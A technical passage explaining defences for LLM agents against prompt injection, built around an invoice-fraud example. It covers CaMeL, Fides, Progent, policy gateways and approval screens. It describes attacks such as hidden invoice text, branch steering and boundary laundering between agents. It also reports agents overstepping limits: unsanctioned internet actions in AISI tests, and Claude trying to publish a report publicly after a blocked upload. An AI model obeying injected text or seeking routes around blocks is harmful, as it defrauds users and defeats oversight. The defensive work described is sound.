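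A provenance rule closes the gap by checking where a value came from. The company could require that the account in any payment come from the supplier record. The interpreter knows that the number ending in 7720 came from an email by way of the quarantined model, so it denies the call, however convincing the invoice was. A program that satisfies the rule replaces the last line with two:

```
    record = look_up_supplier(invoice.supplier)
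    schedule_payment(account=record.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The payment now goes to the account ending in 3391. But the name used to look up the supplier's record came from the invoice, so a system that passes tags from a tool's inputs to its results would mark the account on file as untrusted too. The company would have to make an exception and let the invoice determine which existing supplier is paid. A hostile invoice could then send a payment to the wrong supplier, but not to anyone who isn't already a supplier.

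The amount is harder to handle because it comes from the invoice. A sample rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a money transfer if outside text has influenced either the recipient or the amount, so it would block every invoice payment. The company could instead take amounts from its own purchase orders, or accept an invoice's figure up to a limit. If the printing firm really has changed banks, the rule will also block a legitimate payment until someone updates the record.

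In that last case, the fraudster could still succeed if the assistant told the employee that the firm had changed banks and the record needed updating, and the employee then made the change. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that checks on actions do nothing about misleading text, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded this problem from their goals.

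### Labels for integrity and confidentiality

Information-flow control is the general method behind CaMeL's tags. Every piece of data carries a label, anything computed from it inherits the label, and rules about labels determine which actions may run. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, an agent built at Microsoft that uses two kinds of label.

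An integrity label records whether data is trusted or untrusted. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, so a summary of an internal memo and a stranger's email is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and when two pieces of data are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. If finance and legal may read a contract, and finance and personnel may read a payroll file, only finance may read a note that draws on both.

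Fides applies two basic policies to these labels. A consequential call may run only if the decision to make it, and the arguments that matter, are trusted. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Developers can set the first policy separately for each argument. For a message, they might require a trusted recipient but allow the text to come from a web search. For the accounts assistant, they would require a trusted payee.

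If an ordinary agent reads one email from outside, its whole context is labelled untrusted, and the first policy then blocks every consequential call for the rest of the task. Fides avoids this by hiding untrusted fields in variables, much as the dual LLM pattern does, while leaving trusted fields visible. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but doing so makes the planner's own context untrusted.

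Costa and colleagues prove that Fides satisfies explicit secrecy, rather than the stronger property of noninterference. Explicit secrecy rules out copying secret data directly to somewhere an outsider can see it, but an outsider could still learn something from which actions the agent takes. For example, if the assistant delays a supplier's payment only when the company's balance is low, the delay reveals the low balance even though no message mentions it. Preventing such leaks completely would mean blocking almost every outward action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

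*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agent programs, includes a noninterference theorem, under which changing untrusted data cannot change any value the system labels as trusted. The paper applies this to a CaMeL-style program that finds a recipient's address in an email and sends a message there. An injected prompt can't alter the message's subject or body, but the address remains untrusted because it came from the email.

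The guarantee depends on labels following decisions as well as data. For example, a program might already contain two approved account numbers and ask the quarantined model which one an invoice means. Both numbers are trusted, but the untrusted invoice determines which one the program uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels that follow only data are insufficient for some plans of this kind. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks, one through an indirect dependency and another through an error that an attacker could trigger.

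Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack that names the tools available to the agent. The table compares Fides with a basic agent, with and without the policies. The last four columns give the share of user tasks each completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
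| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros are less informative than the completion rates because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, which guaranteed that the policies covered the attacks. They also reviewed the attacks recorded as successful by hand and removed some, including those that only changed the wording of a text. Averaged over the four suites, completion rates fall from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for Fides with its policies, and to 42% for the basic agent with the same policies.

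A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Many of the remaining banking failures were by design, because the tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, as the program reaches it. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program first. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them, and notes at each point which tools have run and which values are tainted, meaning possibly under outside influence. A model checker, a program that searches all the paths through such a map, then looks for one that breaks a rule. In the notation of temporal logic, the sample rule about transfers is:

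AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". With a version of this rule that covers only the recipient, the model checker would reject the first invoice program and return the path that led to the payment. CaMeLoT turns that path into feedback for the privileged model, which could rewrite the program to use the supplier record. This all happens before the assistant opens an email.

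Rules over whole plans can also require that steps happen in a certain order or that a step eventually happens. A company could require approval before any payment to a new supplier, or require that every disputed invoice eventually reach a person. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven such rules in a simulated security operations centre, where an agent investigates alerts and can disconnect computers. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers mostly chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what the notation can cover but doesn't measure how often such plans occur.

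Some facts, such as who currently has access to a shared file, are unknown until the program runs. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo, and it leaves the others to CaMeL. It also ignores the conditions on branches and loops and assumes the program could take any path, so it will reject some safe plans because of paths that could never occur.

Both systems block some legitimate tasks even when nobody attacks. On AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model and almost no chance to repair a rejected plan, CaMeL completed 49 and CaMeLoT 51. Both blocked the same 17 tasks, including six of the 16 banking tasks. Another 22 plans passed both systems' checks but failed to do what the user wanted, and a stronger planning model would probably reduce that number. The experiment had no unprotected agent for comparison. *ToolFence*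 (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the text.

### When one agent instructs another

Businesses increasingly divide work among several agents, and protecting each one separately leaves the communication between them exposed. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

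The database agent and the orchestrator treated the planted text as data, and their programs didn't change. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats everything the orchestrator sends as instructions from its user, so its privileged model read the planted text as a command and added an email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data is vulnerable for at least one user request.

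The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks any tool result from entering it. The other carries data in variables that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read.

They tested both versions on AgentDojo after dividing its tools among two to four specialised agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where attacks succeeded in 36.1% and 24.6% of cases without protection. The unprotected rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The test used the benchmark's standard attacks, so these low rates don't show that the newer models could resist an adaptive attacker.

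The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so they tested only its protection of control flow. The invoice fraud would have succeeded against this configuration because it changes a value without changing the plan.

CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

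### A new agent for each task

AgentSandbox, a design by Zhang and colleagues, limits the damage by separating a persistent agent from disposable ones. The persistent agent keeps the user's profile and history and never deals with outsiders. For each task, it creates a disposable agent, which contacts outside services and disappears when the task ends. A data minimiser controls what information the disposable agent receives. A firewall checks everything that passes between the disposable agent and the outside world against a fixed format and a set of policies, and a filter inspects the disposable agent's answer before the persistent agent uses it.

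If a disposable agent handled the printing firm's invoice, the hidden line couldn't make it reveal payroll data, because the agent wouldn't have any. The line also couldn't stay in memory and affect the next day's payments. But the agent would still need to be able to pay the firm, and a false account number fits the format of an invoice as well as a true one. The fraud could succeed within a single task unless the firewall compared the number with the supplier record.

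On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentSandbox reduced the average attack success rate across the four suites from 44.4% to 4.3%. When there was no attack, task completion fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 82.0%. With tool filtering, where the model chooses the tools it needs before it starts and loses access to the others, 8.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 71.2% of tasks.

This completion rate is much higher than Fides achieved with the same model, but AgentSandbox offers no comparable guarantee. Its data minimiser and response filter follow policies that the system writes as prompts and refines through experience, so they depend on a language model's judgement. The test also used only one style of attack, which told the agent to do something else before its real task. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to word an attack to get past it.

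### Tasks that depend on what the text says

All these designs work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data contained. Sending a colleague a summary of three emails is data independent because the planner can pass the summary along without reading it, but "Do what this email asks" isn't, because the choice of tools depends on what the email says.

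By their classification, only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks depend on the data, but these include seven of the 16 banking tasks and nine of the 21 Slack tasks. A system that fixes its plan in advance can therefore score well overall and still fail at much of the work a company would want from it. *Trident* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark, ReplanInject, in which part of the plan depends on the same content that carries the injection in 43 of 45 tasks. In 22 of them, the user specifies what to do, but some detail depends on what the agent reads, such as whether a venue has confirmed a booking. In three, the whole plan depends on the content.

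In those three, the goal set at the start of this section conflicts with the task. The user wants the email's contents to determine what the agent does, and noninterference would prevent that. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* calls tasks that must act on untrusted content the deepest open problem for this kind of defence, and notes that there is no principled account of which of these tasks developers can secure.

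Developers can still limit how much untrusted text can affect an agent's decisions. For example, when an agent should add a meeting to a calendar if an email requests one, Fides can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. The planner receives only this answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the date and guests into a variable for the calendar tool. Fides can also restrict the answer to a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply. An attacker could then cause an unwanted meeting but not a payment. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how well it works.

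The accounts assistant's list might contain three actions: pay the account on file, query the invoice, or refer it to a person. These would handle most of the morning's post, but not an email from a manager with ten unrelated jobs in it.

In such cases the agent can ask the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an emailed to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential call. If the agent reads the list without asking for endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent treats it as trusted and completes all ten items without asking again. The paper's agent, Prudentia, builds on Fides. It is given the policies in advance and chooses between asking for endorsement and asking for separate approvals.

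Endorsement is convenient, but it marks the whole document as trusted. An employee endorsing the fraudulent PDF would see an ordinary invoice for £4,200 and unknowingly endorse the white text too. A request to approve the payment itself could at least show the account ending in 7720 beside the one on file. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work and recognise that an attacker may try to manipulate what the user sees.

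They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to strict defences. Benchmarks let an unprotected agent act freely, whereas many real products ask for approval before any consequential action. An ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval. Adding labels and policies raised that to 35.5%, while Fides reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. The restrictions reduce approval requests because the system can prove that some actions are safe and needs to ask only about the others. The comparison assumes that a company would otherwise require approval for every consequential action. For a company that wouldn't, the strict defences' lower completion rates on the usual benchmarks are still a drawback.

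### Browsers and whole computers

Web pages mix trusted and untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues adapted Prudentia to browsing by treating the site's buttons and menus as trusted and hiding users' posts in variables. They tested it on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, and counted an attack as successful if it merely diverted the agent. Attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent in 15–29% of GitLab cases and 36–61% of Reddit cases, depending on the model. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it never needed approval. In most settings it also completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, which the injected text often confused. But the only user tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires reading what other people wrote.

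Controlling a whole computer is harder because an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write its entire program without seeing the screen. The program has to handle whatever might happen, such as a cookie notice, a login page or a failed click, and a quarantined model checks which has occurred. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

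The researchers tested this approach on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 60 of the 339 automatically scored tasks without protection. With the blind planner, it solved 51 in one attempt and 77 within three. Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance fell more. Of the 109 tasks it had solved without protection, it solved 31 with protection in one attempt and 62 within five. Repeated attempts help only if something can recognise the successful one, and retrying a bank payment could pay the supplier twice.

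An attacker can't add steps to these programs, but can influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent followed the branch meant for real cookie notices and clicked through to a site the attacker chose. They then tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the target, but versions of the attack got past both safeguards.

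A provenance rule is difficult to apply when an agent uses a website instead of calling tools. When the accounts assistant calls a payment tool, the account number is a named argument that the interpreter can trace to the supplier record or to the invoice. If the assistant used the bank's website, the same payment would be a series of keystrokes and a click at a point on the screen, and the click would not include a payee for the interpreter to check.

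## Least privilege and checking every tool call

When the accounts assistant calls a payment tool, ordinary software can check the account number and amount against the company's rules before any money moves. This check can stop the payment to the account ending in 7720 even if nobody has recognised the invoice as hostile.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to all of its tools, including those its current task doesn't need. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app with one purpose. A language model can act as many different programs, so no single set of rights suits everything a user might ask for.

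An agent with too much authority can cause trouble even without an attacker. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. They could do this without escaping their test environment because their access was broader than the authority their operators meant to give them.

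### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Role-based access control attaches rights to a role. The accounts assistant might have the accounts clerk role, which lets it read invoices, look up suppliers and schedule payments. Administrators can easily list and audit roles, but this role permits the fraudulent payment because clerks may schedule payments.

Attribute-based access control allows or denies a request based on facts such as the caller, the tool, the arguments and the time. For example, a rule might let the assistant schedule a payment only if the account matches the supplier's record. This blocks payments to a fraudster's account, provided that the software making the decision looks up the record itself. If the assistant supplied the "account on file", hidden text in its input could make it give the fraudster's account there too.

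A capability is a permission for one object or action. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. The company's purchasing software could issue the assistant a ticket to pay the printing firm up to £4,200 at the account ending in 3391, and issue none for the other account. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler, because the ticket identifies which authority the call is using. But the company must know what it owes before the assistant reads the invoices. A purchase order makes that easy, but the amount is hard to know in advance for an unexpected repair.

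*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tests capability tokens on an agent that can delete files. The program issues the tokens before it calls the model, never shows them to the model, and checks them against the file path in the model's tool call. Some test cases use a symbolic link, an entry in one folder that leads to another folder. The path appears to be inside the permitted folder but the file is outside it, so a check that compares only the text of the path would allow the deletion.

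A company can combine these methods. The assistant's role can determine which tools it may use, attributes can limit each call, and a capability can restrict a particularly risky call to one supplier.

### The policy gateway

Developers could list an agent's rights in its prompt and rely on the model to follow them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that the three models it tested didn't do so reliably, even with an explicit list of authorised tools. A policy gateway makes the decision outside the model:

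1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. The gateway identifies the agent from information that the agent can't edit.
3. It works out what the call would do, to what, and where any data or money would go.
4. It fetches the other facts that the rules need, such as the supplier's record.
5. It allows the call, denies it, or holds it for a person.
6. If it allows the call, it adds the credential and sends the call to the tool.

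*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway of this kind from the data company Redpanda. The gateway can also alter a call, for example by reducing the number of records a search may return, and remove fields from the result before it reaches the model. A supplier lookup could then return the account number without the director's home address.

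The gateway can reliably remove a field only if it has a definition of the result's format. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers declared an output format. For the rest, a company would have to supply the format itself and update it whenever the tool changed.

### A payment policy

Several of these systems use Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. AWS's guide *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the AWS gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and that a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". The policy below follows the same logic in simplified notation and adds a third outcome, "ask", which holds the call for a finance manager.

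```
permit  schedule_payment
        when agent is accounts_assistant
        and account = supplier_record(supplier).account
        and amount <= 10000

ask     schedule_payment
        when amount > 5000

forbid  schedule_payment
        when already_paid(supplier, invoice_number)
```

Suppose the assistant proposes to pay the printing firm £4,200 into the account ending in 3391. The gateway finds the same account in the firm's record, confirms that the amount is under both limits, and finds no earlier payment for this invoice number in the payment history. The "permit" rule matches and the other two don't, so the gateway forwards the call to the bank.

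If the hidden line has misled the model, the call names the same firm and amount but the account ending in 7720. That account doesn't match the record, so the "permit" rule fails and the gateway denies the call by default. The policy doesn't rely on recognising the attack, so it would also stop an honest mistake, such as paying the same invoice twice.

### Closing the other routes

The assistant must be able to reach the bank only through the gateway, so it should hold no credentials for its tools. If hidden text leads it to write a script that contacts the bank directly, the bank will reject the request. Bhushan recommends keeping long-lived secrets away from the model and having a gateway add a short-lived credential after the call passes the policy check. A bank password in a settings file that the assistant can read would let such a script bypass the gateway.

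Checks on tool calls can also have less obvious gaps. Millstone and colleagues have the platform supply the agent's identity, because an agent that could state its own in a call could claim to be one with broader rights. They warn that hiding a tool from the agent's list isn't enough if the tool still accepts calls. The gateway must cover every operation a tool offers, including batch payments.

Developers must also decide what happens when the gateway fails. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a set of hand-written checks that let a call through if the checking code crashes, so that bugs don't block legitimate work. Millstone and colleagues deny the call instead. For bank payments, denial is safer, because an attacker who found an invoice number that crashed the check could otherwise get any payment through.

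### How Progent's rules work

A policy that covers everything the assistant might ever do is too broad for any one task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a narrower policy for each task, while ordinary software enforces it. A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, require an exact value, check membership of a list or match a text pattern. For the printing firm's invoice, a rule might be:

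```
allow schedule_payment
  when account == "[account ending 3391]" and amount <= 4200
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any tool call that matches neither. A blocked call can end the task, go to the user for a decision, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads any outside text. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email, look up Slack details and post to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole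 inbox to an attacker, which would require permission to send email.

Progent compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. The proposal is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other proposal is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. To compare the policies, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, to search for a tool call that P′ would allow and P would not. An attacker may persuade the model to propose a new permission, but can't make the solver classify that proposal as a narrowing.

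This guarantee depends on how strict the first policy is. If the employee asks the assistant to pay the morning's invoices, the model might reasonably begin by allowing payments to any account. After reading the fraudulent invoice, it might propose allowing payments only to the account ending in 7720. Because this narrows the policy, Progent would apply it without asking, and the new policy would block payments to the genuine account. If the first policy had required an account from the supplier record, the same proposal would have expanded it.

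### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. A standing policy allowed harmless read-only tools. The table shows the attack success rate for each way of handling proposed changes to the rules.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| All changes approved automatically | 1.0% |
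| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Progent kept task completion close to that of the undefended agent. Only 6% of the proposed changes expanded the agent's permissions, so a person would have had few to review. The attack success rate of zero depends on that reviewer being attentive. The researchers assumed the reviewer would never allow money transfers without restricting the recipient.

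The researchers also tested adaptive attacks, while approving every policy change automatically. One attack added a request to update the policy to the injected text, another used an if-then instruction aimed at the model that writes the rules, and a third used an automated attack tool. The attack success rate rose only slightly. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

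*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that Progent would preserve task completion as well in ordinary work. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in their benchmark do, and each contains helpful instructions from outsiders, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. Agents had an average of 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. Progent's task completion dropped sharply, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for so many tools.

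### Administrators, users and models as authors

Administrators know the company's payment limits and can test a rule before anyone relies on it. But every rule takes work to write and maintain, and small errors are easy to make. AWS's guide to Cedar describes a company that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the accompanying rule requires an amount below 500, so it would wrongly deny a refund of exactly $500.

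A company also has to decide how much other policy authors may change its rules. In Millstone and colleagues' gateway, whoever is responsible for a data source sets the maximum permission, and a policy for a particular agent can only reduce it. Progent also gives a company's standing rules priority, but if those rules don't mention a call, the task policy may allow it. A company using Progent to control payments should therefore write a "forbid" rule for any payment it never wants to make.

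Users know what they want from a task but don't necessarily turn that knowledge into firm rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, and a second relied on automatic review by a model. A third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

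The participants who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group with separate approvals and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

Models can write access rules quickly, and can draw on documents that a company already has. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used one model to translate prompts, tool descriptions and written policies into the policy language Cedar, and another to criticise the result. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. *ActGov* (2026) also has a model draft rules, using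 examples of normal work to find rules that are too strict and past attacks to find missing ones. A solver checks the drafts for violations of fixed security requirements, and an administrator reviews them before they take effect.

A model that writes the rules doesn't also have to enforce them. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks that run in microseconds. The checks use facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never the agent's own claims. The paper also tests a reimplementation of PolicyGuard, which uses a language model to check each call that would change something. Across 250 simulated airline conversations, this version made 347 extra model calls and increased the average running time by 74%.

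A solver can prove that a rule meets a stated requirement, but not that the company chose the right requirement. For the accounts assistant, a model could draft the payment policy from the finance manual, and an administrator could test it on last month's invoices before setting it as the maximum the assistant is allowed to do. The employee would then only have to decide on exceptions.

### What the approver must see

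Under the example policy, a payment of £7,000 to an account on file would wait for a finance manager's approval. The manager needs to see the supplier, both account numbers, the amount and the reason for the hold. The gateway should take these details from the tool call and the records, not from a summary by the assistant, which could repeat anything written in the invoice.

Checking the exact tool call is sometimes not enough to catch a violation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file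 contains.

In one study, 80 volunteers tested four approval screens, with 20 people using each. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
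| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to have helped, although people still approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests with the best screen. It is unclear whether stating the combined effect helped, because the difference between the screens in the last two rows could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each of those two screens.

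### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People in such experiments are probably more attentive than an employee answering prompts all day.

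A language-model classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic had a stake in the result, since it sells the product and was explaining a decision to stop asking users for approval by default. The testers might also have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, the gap is too large for routine approval to look like a strong defence.

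Frequent approval prompts also encourage people to grant broader permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, someone who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script approves whatever the script contains.

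A company can reduce the number of prompts by letting the gateway decide clear cases. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may often have rejected plans out of preference rather than concern for safety, but they were evidently reading them. For the accounts assistant, one review of the morning's unusual payments might get more attention than forty separate prompts.

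### Binding approval to the call

An approval should apply only to the call that the person saw. Otherwise the finance manager could approve £7,000 for the account on file, and the assistant could use the approval to send the money elsewhere. Millstone and colleagues have the gateway store the complete call while it awaits approval, and tie the approval to a digest, a short code computed from the call's contents. If the assistant changes the account or the amount, the digest no longer matches.

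The gateway should also record who approved the call and under which version of the policy. An approval needs a deadline and must work only once, so that a repeated message can't cause a second payment. Redpanda's commercial product includes a durable approval process, but the version the researchers released and tested can hold a call but never sends it on.

### Damage from permitted calls

The gateway can approve every call correctly and still allow harm. Hidden text could make the assistant tell the accounts clerk by email that the printing firm has changed banks. The policy allows emails to the clerk and, once the clerk updates the record, payments to the account ending in 7720. Shi and colleagues do not aim for Progent to stop attacks that affect only text, or attacks that need no more authority than the user's task. The company would also need a rule for the clerk, such as phoning the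 supplier on a known number before changing its bank details.

A policy that checks each tool call separately can miss the damage done by a series of calls. For example, an assistant that is allowed to update supplier records and make payments can replace a supplier's account number and then pay the new account, and both calls will pass. The simplest fix is to remove the assistant's permission to change account numbers. The company could also block payments to any account changed within the past few days until someone has confirmed the change.

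Limits on amounts have a similar weakness. A payment of £12,000 exceeds the policy's limit, but three payments of £4,000 with different invoice numbers don't. A daily limit would stop this only if the gateway had a reliable record of earlier payments and processed simultaneous calls one at a time. If it processed them in parallel, it could check two calls against the same total and approve both, even if together they exceeded the limit.

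To handle the file sent to the auditor, Hossain and colleagues track which data went into each file, a form of the provenance tracking that CaMeL and Fides use. Their monitor caught 89.2% of the violations in 120 test cases. The monitor reports missing evidence separately from violations, and its strict version blocks the call in either case.

### What a denial reveals

If the gateway gives a reason when it denies a call, the agent can often correct its mistake. By default, Progent returns a reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. But a message saying that a supplier's account number should end in 3391 reveals part of the supplier's bank details to an agent that may be following an attacker's instructions. Millstone and colleagues return only a general failure message. The gateway can still log the full reason for administrators to review.

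*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents also tend to look for another route after a denial. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic check blocked the attempt. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how long an agent can keep trying other routes.

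Even a result with no explanation can reveal information. If the assistant can't read salaries but can search for employees by salary, the number of matches will show whether a guess is right. Millstone and colleagues observed such a leak in one trial, where an agent inferred protected information from the number of rows left after filtering. In four other cases, an agent's final answer contained an exact protected value that the gateway had kept out of the agent's context.

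## Proving which agent is calling

A policy gateway can easily identify the accounts assistant because the same company runs both. This is harder for the bank, which receives a request to pay £4,200 over the internet, where anyone can send a request with the assistant's name on it. The bank needs proof that the assistant sent the request before applying any rule about what the assistant may do.

The assistant's identifier is its name, such as "accounts-assistant" at the company's domain. It isn't secret, so quoting it doesn't prove that the caller is the assistant. The credential ties that name to something only the assistant's program has. The bank authenticates the assistant by checking the credential, then decides whether to authorise the payment.

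### How a digital signature works

The strongest credentials rely on digital signatures. The assistant's program generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. To sign a payment request, the program computes a digest of the request and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The bank recomputes the digest from the request it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

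RSA, a widely used signature scheme, does this with remainders. In a toy version, the program multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33. The public key is 33 with the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. If the digest of the request is 4, the program signs and the bank checks as follows, where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33:

signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

check = 16³ mod 33 = 4

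The two exponents undo each other because 3 × 7 is one more than 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1).

Suppose someone changes the account number in transit, so the digest becomes 9. The signature still gives 4, so the bank rejects the request. To sign the altered version, the attacker would need the exponent 7, which anyone can work out after factoring 33. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits to make factoring impractical.

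A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message. It doesn't show who that was or why they signed.

### Certificates and bearer tokens

An issuer that the bank trusts signs a certificate containing the assistant's identifier, its public key and an expiry time, so the bank can tell whose key it has. The bank checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time, then checks that the caller can sign with the matching private key, which a thief who has copied only the certificate cannot do.

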